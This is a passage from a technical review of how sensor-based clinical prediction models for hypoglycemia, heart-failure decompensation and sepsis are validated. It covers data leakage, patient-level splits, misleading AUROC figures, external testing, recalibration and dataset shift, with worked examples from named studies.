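Leakage can also happen before the split. Suppose a sensor reads 90 mg/dL at 2:00, loses its signal, and reads 60 at 2:30. If a researcher fills the gap with a straight line, the value at 2:15 is 75, and a model predicting from 2:15 uses a fall that nobody could have known about until 2:30. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, recommends splitting the data before any gap-filling or scaling, and scoring the model only against glucose values that the sensor recorded.

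### What each split imitates

| Split | Test data | Use it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| By reading | Random windows from everyone | Almost none, since the model has already seen the readings on either side |
| By time | Later weeks from the same people | A personal model that learns from someone's first weeks and then keeps running |
| By patient | People who are not in the training data | A finished model on a new patient |
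| By patient and time | Later weeks from new people | A model built this year for next year's patients |

A split by time needs a gap between the training and test periods. Without one, a model with a 24-hour window would base its first prediction after the cut-off date on almost a full day of training data. The gap should be at least as long as the window plus the prediction horizon.

Splitting each person's readings between the training and test data also lets a model recognise the person instead of the disease. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed barely separates the groups. But if each person has ten recordings and nine of them are in the training data,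 the model learns that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and it classifies all the remaining recordings correctly.

They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13% in the studies that split by person. The two groups of studies covered different problems, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Both groups were cited about equally often.

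The practice continues despite that warning. Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, rebuilt five published models that estimate glucose from the optical pulse signal, the kind a smartwatch records. Their main dataset covered more than 4,600 surgical patients. Each laboratory glucose value came with 16 minutes of pulse signal, which they cut into short windows, all labelled with that value. When such windows are split at random between training and testing, a model can score well just by recognising which recording a window came from.

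The models looked competitive when tested on people from the training data. On new people, nearly all of them did only about as well as a rule that always guesses the average glucose. Over 90% of their predictions still fell in the acceptable zones A and B of the error grid, but so did over 90% of the constant guesses.

### The ECG study: 81% or 60%

Tseng, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Hypoglycemia Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes With Electrocardiography Beat Ensembles*, tried to detect low glucose from the shape of the heartbeat. Ten people with type 1 diabetes wore a chest strap and a CGM for about two weeks. Two had too few lows to use. The team trained a separate neural network for each of the other eight to estimate, from a single heartbeat, the probability that glucose was low.

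They then tested the same kind of network in two ways. In the first, they split each person's five-minute glucose readings at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. In the second, they held out whole days. They scored both at the cut-off where sensitivity equals specificity, so guessing would give 50%. The random split gave 81% and the day split 60%.

Tseng and colleagues explain that most lows last longer than five minutes, so a random split puts parts of the same low in both the training and test sets, and that heartbeats recorded close together look alike whatever the glucose level. They call the two figures upper and lower bounds on the accuracy. The 60% is much nearer to what a user would experience, because a user's device would not have been trained on part of the low it was trying to detect.

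Even the 60% needs careful interpretation. Every test day had to contain a low, because sensitivity can't be calculated without one, so the result leaves out false alarms on days without lows. Tseng and colleagues also trained on days before and after the test day, but a real device can't train on future days. The smartwatch study *Personalized machine learning models for noninvasive hypoglycemia detection* made the same compromises because a strict split by time could have left no lows in the last few days to test on.

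About 5% of the eight people's readings were low. At that rate, about 7% of alerts would be correct if sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, compared with 18% if both were 81%. Combining the predictions from all the heartbeats in a five-minute period raised accuracy from 60% to 65%. Each network was trained and tested on data from the same person, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a new person.

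### Quiet periods that are too quiet

The second way to inflate a result is to choose which event-free periods the model is tested on. In the first section's example clinic, 20 of 1,000 patient-weeks ended in decompensation. The model caught 15 of them and raised 147 false alerts. Suppose 200 of the event-free weeks were messy, with infections, new drugs or bad nights, and 100 of them set off an alert. The other 780 were calm, and 47 set off an alert.

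| Event-free weeks in the test | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All 980 | 85% | 9% |
| Only the 780 calm ones | 94% | 24% |
| 20 calm ones, one for each event | 94% | 93% |

The model and its sensitivity are the same in every row. Picking only calm event-free weeks distorts specificity, AUROC, PPV and calibration. Picking one event-free week per event at random, whether calm or messy, would distort only PPV and calibration, leaving specificity and AUROC about right on average.

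Choosing the moment of prediction has a similar effect. *Explainable machine learning model for in-hospital hypoglycemia risk* describes a model that made its prediction at the last normal glucose reading before hypoglycemia for patients who developed it, and at a randomly chosen normal reading for the others. A nurse can't know at the time that a reading is the last normal one, and glucose is more likely to be falling then than at a random normal reading.

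A model can look much more accurate when it is scored once per hospital stay than when every prediction is scored. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a hospital model for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, in both ways on the same 31,951 stays. First they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest in the whole stay if sepsis never came, and got an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Then they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, which is 24 false alerts for every true one.

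Part of the difference comes from high scores long before sepsis, which the first method ignores and the second counts as false alarms. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off an alert. The gap was narrower in an earlier test of the model in four hospital systems, which Tuttle and colleagues cite. The AUROC in that test was 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction.

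### Few events, many windows

The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on the number of events. For a sensitivity p measured on n events, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

This formula works badly for small n, so the table uses a corrected version (the Wilson interval).

| Events caught | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
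| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

Adding thousands of stable days makes the estimate of specificity more precise, but not the estimate of sensitivity. Cutting the recordings into more windows also helps very little. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) compared two models that recognise activities from motion sensors. Overlapping each window with the next by 75% gave almost four times as many test windows as using no overlap, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information.

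They also simulated pairs of equally good models. A statistical test that treats every window as independent should find a false difference about 5% of the time. With 75% overlap between windows, it found one 16.9% of the time, and 72.4% of the time when it was used to judge which model would do better on new people. Counting each person once reduced the 72.4% to 5.5%.

Trying many versions of a model on the same small test set adds another error, because the best score is partly luck. With nine events and an AUROC near 0.6, the standard error is about 0.1. If a team tests 28 equally good models and their errors are independent, the best will score about 0.8 on average. Real models make similar mistakes, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it doesn't disappear. Nested cross-validation corrects for this by choosing the version in an inner loop and scoring it in an outer loop, on data that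 played no part in the choice. LINK-HF had neither this protection nor a separate test group.

### A good AUROC with almost every alert false

Suppose a heart-failure model runs daily, and 10 of 10,000 patient-days come just before an event. The model raises an alert on 8 of those 10 days and on 10% of the other days. If its scores follow bell curves, its AUROC is about 0.93. But 999 of its 1,007 alerts are false, so its PPV is 0.8%.

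AUROC doesn't reflect this because it measures false alerts as a share of event-free days, and there are so many event-free days that even a small share produces many false alerts. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% at the same sensitivity looks like a modest gain on the ROC curve, but it cuts the false alerts to 100 and raises the PPV to 7.4%.

A precision-recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) for every possible cut-off. It shows, for example, what share of alerts will be real at a cut-off that catches 70% of events. The area under the curve, PR-AUC, is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, so 0.20 is poor if half the windows contain an event and good if one in a hundred does. This makes PR-AUC hard to compare between studies, and a study that discards most of its event-free periods inflates its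 PR-AUC.

### Two wrist-sensor studies from one research group

In *Noninvasive Multiparameter Monitoring for the Detection of Decompensated Heart Failure*, Herkert, van Leunen and colleagues (2025) gave patients a wrist device when they left a Dutch hospital after decompensation. They analysed data from 17 people over three months and recorded nine events: seven increases in diuretic dose, one readmission and one death. They divided the recordings into 14-day segments, nine with an event and 1,209 without.

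The 1,218 segments of 14 days must overlap heavily, because 17 people followed for about 92 days each have room for only about 110 separate ones. Herkert and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to compare 28 combinations of seven model types and four ways of handling the shortage of events. The combination they chose, which made extra copies of the event segments, had an AUROC of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 96%. When they left each patient out of training in turn and tested on that patient, the AUROC was 0.59 and the sensitivity 5.3%.

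They put the drop down to the difficulty of predicting rare events in one person at a time. Leakage is a likelier explanation for much of it. The five-fold test apparently didn't keep each patient's segments together, and some copied events may have ended up in the test data. A sensitivity of 96% isn't possible with nine events counted once, since eight of nine is 89%. (Neither is 5.3%, so these figures may be averages over several runs.)

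Herkert and colleagues report a specificity of 97.2% on 1,209 stable segments, which means about 34 false alerts, and a sensitivity of 5.3% on nine events, which means less than one true alert. Most alerts would therefore be false, although they stress the specificity and write that an alert probably means that decompensation will follow.

The circadian study did better. In *Predicting acute decompensated heart failure using circadian markers*, van Es, van Leunen and colleagues (2025) fitted a smooth 24-hour curve to each day's heart rate and gave a neural network the curve's average, height and time of peak. In the 21 days before an event, the average rose from 70.6 to 73.6 beats per minute, and the height fell from 8.3 to 4.9. They tested the network on each patient in turn after training it on the others, and reached an AUROC of 0.74, with 74% sensitivity and 73% specificity. They balanced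 the classes only in the training data.

| | Wrist-device study | Circadian study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 17 | 65 |
| Window | 14 days, overlapping | 21 days, probably separate |
| Windows with and without an event | 9 and 1,209 | 35 and 391 |
| AUROC, each patient left out | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.39 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.84 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which treats windows as independent and so makes the intervals too narrow. They overlap, so the two results are compatible. Herkert and colleagues report an interval of 0.54 to 0.64, which is far too narrow for nine events.

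The circadian figure also comes from selected periods. van Es and colleagues dropped periods with changes in heart-failure drugs, or with hospital stays or emergency visits for other reasons. They excluded eight more patients because an adverse event made a window impossible to label cleanly. An alert system would have to keep working in all of these cases. The network also scored 21-day blocks that ended at the event, whereas a daily system has to predict without knowing whether a block ends at an event.

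Even on the cleaned data, the PPV was 20%, so four of five alerts were false. The PR-AUC was 0.21, well above the 0.082 expected from guessing. The AUROC was 0.74, but that indicates little about how many alerts are false.

Some of the 0.74 may also reflect differences between patients. Atrial fibrillation, which can flatten the daily heart-rate rhythm, was present in 21 of the 24 patients who had events and 20 of the 41 who didn't. A network that detected atrial fibrillation would score above 0.5 without detecting any change over time. Testing the network only within the 22 patients who had both kinds of window would help to separate differences between patients from changes over time.

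The studies share several authors and one hospital, Máxima Medical Centre near Eindhoven, but their recordings are different. According to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen, the wrist-device study has its own registration and took place only at Máxima. The circadian data come from a separate trial that also recruited at a second hospital and used a different Philips device, according to *Telerehabilitation in patients with recent hospitalisation due to acute decompensated heart failure* (van Leunen, de Lathauwer and colleagues, 2023). Some patients could still have joined both, and neither paper reports whether any did. The papers are best read as two studies of similar patients by one group, not as independent confirmation of each other.

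The trial plan also assigned half the patients to an 18-week programme with exercise training, which can change heart rate for reasons unrelated to congestion.

### Questions to ask of an internal result

- Are the people in the test data also in the training data? If so, does the intended use involve a model that already knows its user?
- Did the team fill gaps, rescale values, choose inputs or copy rare events before they split the data?
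- How many separate windows could the study hold? Multiply patients by days and divide by the window length. If the paper reports many more, the windows overlap.
- How many events were there, and in how many patients? Is the reported sensitivity a possible fraction of that number?
- Which periods did the team leave out, and would the model have to run during them?
- Did the model make a prediction every day for everyone, or only at moments chosen after the outcome was known?
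- How many versions did the team try, and did they choose between them on the same data that produced the headline figure?
- What share of alerts would be real at the base rate in the clinic, and how many alerts would each patient get in a month?
- How well does a trivial rule do on the same test, such as repeating the last reading or always guessing the average?

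## Testing a model on new patients, hospitals and devices

External validation tests a finished model on patients from outside the study that produced it. Researchers use the term loosely, so the first things to check are whether the model was final before testing and how much the test patients differed from those used to develop it.

### What has to stay frozen

Freezing a model means keeping its weights, the code that fills gaps and rescales readings, the definition of the event and the alert cut-off unchanged. Rescaling is easy to get wrong. If a model subtracts its training average of 72 from each heart rate, and testers at a hospital where patients average 80 subtract 80 instead, they have adapted the model to their hospital. That may be sensible, but the results then apply only to the adapted model. Computing a personal baseline from each new patient's first days is fine if that step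 was part of the model from the start.

The cut-off matters just as much. If testers use the new data to pick a cut-off that catches 90% of events, the 90% is no longer a finding, because they chose it. The test does measure the specificity at that cut-off, but nobody could have obtained that result on the first day of use, before the new data were available.

The new patients must also have played no part in development, including the choice between versions. Beyond that minimum, some tests are much more demanding than others. From weakest to strongest:

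| Test | What is new | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A later year at the same hospital | Patients, and perhaps drugs and software | Local habits, such as whom the hospital admits |
| Stored data from another hospital, run by the developers | Place, staff and mix of patients | The gaps and errors of live use |
| Stored data from another hospital and another device | The sensor and its software as well | The same, and developers can still choose which cohorts to publish |
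| Stored data, run by a separate team | People with no stake in the result | The gaps and errors of live use |
| A prospective blinded run by a separate team, which scores data as they arrive and shows nobody the scores | Live data | What people do when they see an alert |

A model's test results can change from one year to another even at the same hospital. *Prediction and Analysis of Heart Failure Decompensation Events Based on Telemonitored Data* (Kerexeta, Larburu and colleagues, 2023) used eight years of records from a home-monitoring programme at Basurto Hospital in Bilbao. Treatment at home counted as a decompensation in the first four years but not in the last four, because the programme no longer documented it. A model trained on the early years and tested on the later ones would appear to raise more false alarms, even if the patients were the same.

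The ranking doesn't account for study size, and a strong design with few events can be less informative than a weak one with thousands. GluFormer was tested broadly, on 19 outside cohorts, but these tests mostly covered traits rather than warnings.

### HFPred in three European cohorts

HFPred predicts decompensation from daily home measurements and a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Its training data came from 242 patients at Basurto Hospital. *Artificial Intelligence to Prevent Mobile Heart Failure Patients Decompensation in Real Time* (2018) is almost certainly the development study, because it describes a model built on 242 heart-failure patients whom the Basque public health service followed for 44 months. The best version was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines warning signs as separate pieces of evidence, and it had an AUROC of 0.67. It cut false alerts to 7.8 per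 patient per year, from 28.6 with the alerts already in use.

Lladó, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter Prospective Blind External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, then tested the model in three European cohorts, a design that belongs near the bottom row of the table. They report that the model identified decompensations accurately but also raised false alarms, mainly because of measurement errors and outside factors they could not control. Their summary gives no AUROC, sensitivity or false-alarm rate to compare with the 0.67 and the 7.8 from Bilbao, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy the model lost in these cohorts.

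The cohorts were probably small. The test seems to have come from SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for older people, whose heart-failure pilot in Mallorca was managed by Lladó. That pilot enrolled nine people for three months, and its data were to be used to test the decompensation model, according to the trials.co registry entry *Digital App and Platform for Supporting Medicines Control and Optimization*. Based on the labels in Kerexeta and colleagues' data, patients in Bilbao had about 1.3 decompensations each per year. At that rate, nine people would have about three in three months. If the model caught all three, its sensitivity would be 100%, with a confidence interval from 44% to 100%.

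According to the same entry, doctors in Mallorca were to check a dashboard of each patient's measurements every working day and could call anyone who worried them. So even if they were blind to HFPred's score, they saw most of the data that went into it. If a doctor noticed a rising weight and changed the treatment, an alert that day would count as false. Participants could also type their readings into the app by hand, and a mistyped weight can look like a sudden fluid gain.

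Project documents use "validation" in a weaker sense. *SHAPES* (2026), a project summary from MOIC, the Northern Irish centre that led the medicines pilots, lists validation of the ability to generate risk scores. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry for a pilot of the same app likewise includes an outcome that counts how many HFPred scores the software successfully generated per person. This count is useful because a model can't work without its inputs, but it doesn't measure whether the scores were right.

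Kerexeta and colleagues built a successor model on 488 patients from the same programme. To make it easier to use at other hospitals, they dropped background information that those hospitals might not have collected and alerts that needed clinicians' involvement. The model's AUROC was 0.72 in cross-validation and 0.69 on held-out patients. The held-out test was still internal, and there may have been slight leakage between the training and test sets. The hospital had changed its pseudonymous patient numbers, so some people appear in the data as two patients, and a split by patient number could put one person in both sets.

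### TRUE-HF on a different watch

The Toronto team's outside patients were 193 Americans with heart failure in All of Us, a US research programme. They wore Fitbits instead of Apple Watches, which left fewer usable sensors, so the team could not test its original model unchanged. It built a version that needs fewer inputs and tested that.

| | Toronto, Apple Watch | All of Us, Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
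| Model | Full | Reduced |
| Hazard ratio per 10% drop | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.37 to 9.55 | 1.03 to 1.69 |
| Median time from first 10% drop to event | 7.4 days | 21 days |

If the weekly risk is 1%, the same drop would raise it to 3.6% using the Toronto figure but only to 1.3% using the American one. Over 1,000 such weeks, that is 26 extra events compared with 3.

The second column supports the claim that a fall in estimated fitness comes before unplanned care in another group with another device. The University of Toronto abstract presents this as external validation of the findings, but it doesn't validate the original model, which was never run on these patients. The sensors, software, country and patients all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change weakened the link. Chance may also partly explain the weaker link, since the intervals overlap and a rough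 test of the difference gives a P value of about 0.05. Age may be another factor. Ivezić and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier study of All of Us Fitbit users with cardiovascular disease were notably younger than patients seen in heart-failure clinics.

The team could separate some of these causes by running the reduced model on the Toronto patients, using only the inputs that a Fitbit supplies. If the hazard ratio were also near 1.3 there, the missing sensors would explain most of the loss. If it stayed near 3.6, differences in the patients, the Fitbit's own readings or the way each cohort recorded its events would be more likely causes.

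The longer median warning on the Fitbit is not clearly an advantage, because first drops were also less closely linked to events. A noisy estimate would produce both results, since some first drops would come at random, long before any event.

The developers also ran the external test themselves. A follow-up study, TRUE-HF2, is designed to test prospectively whether changes in the watch data precede decompensation, admission and death, according to its listing on TrialX.

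### A glucose model that crossed from China to the United States

In *Generalization of a Deep Learning Model for Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Based Hypoglycemia Prediction* (2024), Shao, Pan and colleagues tested an LSTM on patients from another country without changing its weights. The architecture is dated, but few glucose models have had a larger external test. Its inputs were six hours of sensor data plus age, sex, type of diabetes and HbA1c, and it predicted whether glucose 30 minutes later would be normal, between 54 and 70 mg/dL, or below 54. They trained it on 134 Chinese patients, tuned it on 29 and tested it on another 29. Then they ran it on 427 people in the United States, mostly of European ancestry.

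| AUROC | China, 29 held-out people | US, all 427 | US, type 2 | US, type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 54–70 | 0.972 | 0.946 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Glucose below 54 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.959 |

Shao and colleagues describe this as a minor loss of about 3%, but the share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly rose from 2.8% to 5.4% for mild lows and from 0.4% to 3.6% for serious ones. Neither increase makes it a bad model at 30 minutes, but the AUROC alone makes the decline look small.

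Much of the drop in AUROC for mild lows seems to come from the different mix of patients. In the Chinese data, 175 of 192 people had type 2 diabetes, while 268 of the 427 Americans had type 1. Among Americans with type 2, the AUROC for mild lows was almost the same as in China. For serious lows, the AUROC fell by two points even within type 2.

The test was narrower than a move from Chinese to American patients might suggest. Both groups wore Medtronic sensors that needed finger-prick calibration, and the American recordings come from a study published in 2008, so the model was moved to an older dataset. Shao and colleagues also excluded 72 of the original 264 Chinese participants because their sensors disagreed with finger-prick readings by more than 15% on average. An alert system in everyday use would include people with inaccurate sensors. The model also scored every reading separately.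 Once a low has lasted more than half an hour, the model's input already includes it, so long lows add many easy successes.

Shao and colleagues chose the cut-off using the American data, rather than fixing it beforehand, so that the model would detect 90% of mild lows. Its specificity was then 88.4%. Mild lows made up about 3% of the American readings, so roughly one alert in five would be correct. The paper did not report calibration, but the model will probably underestimate risk for Americans because it was trained on Chinese data, in which mild lows were only 1.2% of readings.

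### Why a score falls

A fall in AUROC suggests that the model has lost discrimination, meaning that it no longer ranks risky periods above safe ones as well as it did. This happens when the patterns it learned don't hold in the new setting, perhaps because the new sensor responds differently. AUROC can also fall when every predicted risk is still correct.

Suppose a heart-failure model predicts each patient's true weekly risk exactly. At the first hospital, half the patients have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 10%, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. A second hospital monitors only people who have just been discharged, half with a risk of 6% and half with a risk of 10%. The model's predictions are still exact, but the AUROC drops to 0.57 because the patients' risks are closer together.

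Testers can check whether a different mix of patients explains a fall in AUROC at a new hospital by calculating what the AUROC would be there if all the predicted risks were correct. If the observed AUROC matches this value, the patient mix explains the fall, but if it is clearly lower, the model itself is performing worse. Reporting both figures takes one extra line in a table and would make studies like Shao and colleagues' much easier to interpret.

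Errors measured on different patient groups aren't always comparable. Carvalho and Liang (2024), in *Glucose Prediction with Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Models on Three Distinct Populations*, trained one small network on a person with type 1 diabetes and tested it on other groups. Its RMSE was 6.6 mg/dL in type 1 diabetes and 9.5 mg/dL in type 2. But each forecast was for the next reading, which came after 5 minutes in the type 1 data and 15 minutes in the type 2 data, so the higher error doesn't show that the network had trouble with type 2 diabetes. The raw error was smaller in prediabetes than in type 1, but it was larger once they divided it by how much glucose varied in each group (0.22 versus 0.12).

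A model can keep its discrimination but lose its calibration at a new hospital, for instance one with half as many decompensations because its patients are healthier or its doctors admit fewer people. Loss of calibration is the easiest kind of performance loss to repair.

### Recalibrating on local data

The usual repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its output:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

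Here p is the model's prediction, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. Changing a moves all the risks up or down together. Changing b spreads them out or pulls them together, and a value below 1 means the original predictions were too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 1, the predictions stay the same. To find a and b, a hospital runs the model on its own patients, records what happens and fits a logistic regression with logit(p) as the only input.

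Suppose a new clinic collects 1,200 patient-weeks. The model assigned a 5% risk to 1,000 of them and a 40% risk to the other 200, so the predicted total was 130 decompensations, but 72 occurred. Logistic recalibration on these data gives an intercept a = −1.42 and a slope b = 0.60.

| Model's risk | Expected events | Observed events | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1,000 weeks) | 50 | 40 | 4% |
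| 40% (200 weeks) | 80 | 32 | 16% |

For a later patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the corrected logit is 0.60 × logit(0.20) − 1.42 = −2.25, which is a risk of about 10%. If the clinic phones anyone with a risk above 15%, it would no longer call this patient.

The intercept a can be calculated without new patients when a known share of one group was discarded at random to balance the data. Kerexeta and colleagues had 3,220 days that came before a decompensation and 127,878 that did not, and they kept a random 4,000 of the latter. In their high-risk category, 67% of test days came before a decompensation. Correcting for the discarded days, with the slope b = 1 and a = ln(4,000 / 127,878) = −3.46, lowers the 67% to 6%. A nurse who read the 67% as a patient's risk would overestimate that risk by a factor of eleven.

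As long as b is positive, the correction doesn't change the AUROC. Local recalibration is therefore enough when the model still ranks local patients about as well as their mix allows and the same correction suits all of them. If the model overstates risk for patients with one brand of watch and understates it for those with another, a single correction will average the two errors and could leave both groups with wrong risks. The model needs refitting if it no longer ranks patients well, or if a key input means something different on the new device.

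Recalibration also needs local events. With 20 events, uncertainty in the intercept a alone means the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to one and a half times the estimated odds. A clinic with so few events would do better to fix the slope b at 1 and estimate only a.

### How often anyone checks, and the two checklists

Shao and colleagues and Carvalho and Liang both write that most earlier work in their area of glucose modelling had stopped at internal validation. For heart failure, Occhino (2026) reviews 58 prognostic models from 44 studies with 362,759 patients and reports that 86% had internal or external validation or both. A model counts towards that figure even if its developers only cross-validated it on their own patients, so the share tested on new patients could be lower. The review also provides little evidence on sensor data, because 79% of the models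 used only clinical data, and only 12% of the models used machine learning.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models. Studies should report the source and dates of their data, how they handled missing data and rare events, and how they chose their sample size. For an external test, the most useful item covers differences between the training and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs. Studies should also report calibration, discrimination, performance in subgroups, any recalibration, and where to find the code. A study can meet every item and still be badly designed, because the checklist only covers what the authors disclose.

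Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, from 2025, to judge a study's design. They answer 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its evaluation. The questions cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For the evaluation, reviewers rate the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. They separately judge applicability, or whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the use they have in mind.

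The three tests above have different problems. The missing calibration in Shao and colleagues' study is an analysis problem, and so is their choice of cut-off on the test data. It is unclear whether TRUE-HF's Fitbit result applies to the Apple Watch model. If HFPred's cohorts were all as small as the one in Mallorca, they had too few events for an informative analysis. Such problems are common. Reviewers of 18 hypoglycemia models for adults rated only two of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

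### One broad test, or a local test everywhere

Suppose a model does well in a large external test at five hospitals, and a sixth wants to use it. There is a case for testing it again at the sixth, and at regular intervals, because the first results describe only five hospitals at one time. The sixth may use a different sensor patch, discharge people earlier or have half the admission rate. An average over the first five also hides how much they differed from each other, so a manager at the sixth can't tell from it how well the model will work there. Hospitals also change after the test, for reasons that the next section covers, so a model that has been externally validated may not stay valid.

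One objection is that such testing takes too much time and work. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 events in an external test. The example clinic from the first section, with 100 patients and 20 decompensations in ten weeks, would need almost a year to collect them, and a practice with ten patients would need almost ten years. Meanwhile, the model would run without showing its predictions to staff, so no patient would benefit. Staff would still have to fit the devices, chase missing data and check every admission. MOIC lists similar problems in the SHAPES pilots, including recruitment, connection problems between devices and doubts about who was responsible for watching the data.

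Small local tests can also lead sites to reject good models and adopt poor ones by chance. Suppose each site waits for only ten events and accepts any model that catches at least seven. A model that truly catches half of all events would pass at about 17% of sites, while one that truly catches three-quarters would fail at about 22%.

I think both sides are right about heart failure. Their disagreement depends on how much a given model's performance varies from one hospital to the next, which nobody knows yet. If it varies little, one broad test is nearly enough and repeating it is a waste, but if it varies a lot, the average is a poor guide and local checks are worth the money. Estimating the variation would require testing the same frozen model, with the same event definition, at a dozen or more hospitals. A shared protocol would spread the cost, because each site could contribute ten or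 twenty events and use the other sites' data to make its own estimate more precise.

Some local checks need no events. The example model raised an alert in 16% of patient-weeks. If a new clinic with 100 patients gets 30 alerts in the first week instead of the expected 16, that is too many to be chance, and staff should check the sensors before the patients. Comparing the total numbers of predicted and actual events takes longer but still needs far fewer than 100 events.

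Testing a glucose model on new groups is usually inexpensive, because lows are frequent and users' own sensors record them. Twenty people with insulin-treated diabetes have about 100 lows below 70 mg/dL in a week. An app developer could run a model for a new group of users, or on a new sensor, without updating it or showing its predictions, and find out within two weeks whether it still works.

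## Why performance changes when patients, devices or treatment change

A model estimates P(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given sensor inputs x. The outcome might be low blood glucose within 30 minutes or a hospital admission within a week. P(x) describes how common each pattern of inputs is, and P(y) is the base rate of the outcome. Any of the three can differ between the patients in the training data and the patients the model is later used for.

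### Covariate, base-rate and concept shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(y|x), doesn't. Suppose a team trains a glucose model on adults whose glucose rarely falls faster than 2 mg/dL a minute, and the model is then used by young children, whose glucose often falls by 4 mg/dL a minute. Even if the same fall from the same level carries the same risk in both groups, the model predicts steep falls badly because its training data contain few of them. More varied training data would fix this.

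In base-rate shift, P(y) changes but the readings that come before an event, P(x|y), look the same as before. The first section's example model had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85% in a clinic where 2% of patient-weeks ended in decompensation. In a clinic where the figure is 1%, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but PPV falls from 9% to 5%. Every predicted risk is now too high as well. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, the correction is

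new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

which turns a predicted risk of 20% into 11%. This is the adjustment to the intercept in local recalibration.

In concept shift, the relationship between signal and outcome, P(y|x), changes in a way that the base rate doesn't explain. For example, a resting heart rate of 66 means something different in a patient taking drugs that lower heart rate than in an untreated patient. The model needs data on outcomes in treated patients, so more data from untreated patients would not help.

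In practice, these changes usually occur together, and a single performance measure can miss their effects. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports on a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested on six later years. Its AUROC was 0.86 in training and averaged 0.875 in the later years. But the average error in its forecast of beds needed each day grew from 0.04 to 7.4, mostly between 2020 and 2022.

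Model performance doesn't always decline so quickly. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained a model on Scottish records up to 2014 and found that it predicted emergency admissions as well in 2017 as in 2015. Its inputs came from national databases of hospital visits and prescriptions, which change less often than the commercial products that sensor data depend on.

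### Differences between devices

Each manufacturer samples and processes the optical signal in its own way. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025), an Apple Watch recorded heart rate about every 5 seconds during exercise, a Garmin tracker every 2 to 15 seconds, and a SlateSafety armband every 10 seconds. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) compared four watches with a chest strap on 58 adults riding an exercise bike. The average error was 2.5 beats per minute for Apple, 2.9 for Garmin, 3.4 for Samsung and 3.9 for Fitbit.

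All four are within the 5 beats per minute that a consumer testing standard allows, but a warning system has to detect changes of about that size. Suppose a patient's nightly heart rate has a standard deviation of 2 beats, and she replaces her watch with one that reads 3 beats higher. Her z-score rises by 1.5 overnight although her heart hasn't changed. Restarting her personal baseline solves this, provided the change of watch is recorded in the software.

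Software updates are harder to notice. During the study by Mulholland and colleagues, Garmin sent out three updates and SlateSafety two, and the researchers could not refuse them. The researchers didn't expect the updates to affect their results, and they may have been right. But even when a team freezes its model's weights, updates can change the software that produces the model's inputs. Manufacturers can also stop supporting a device. Kostrna and colleagues started with a fifth device, a research wristband, and dropped it for this reason.

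### Skin tone, movement and circulation

Optical sensors mostly use green light, which the skin pigment melanin absorbs. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap on 25 young adults. At rest, the Fitbit's average error was 2.3 beats per minute for people with light skin and 3.0 for people with dark skin. During hard cycling, it was 3.5 for light skin and 16.5 for dark skin.

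Mulholland and colleagues measured skin colour with an instrument instead of judging it by eye, and found a much smaller effect. Skin colour made no significant difference to the average error of the Apple and Garmin devices, and a difference of only about 1 beat per minute for the armband. However, the ten participants with dark skin, 36% of the group, accounted for 56% to 62% of the extreme errors, depending on the device. They also accounted for half of the Apple Watch's unexplained gaps and 85% of the armband's.

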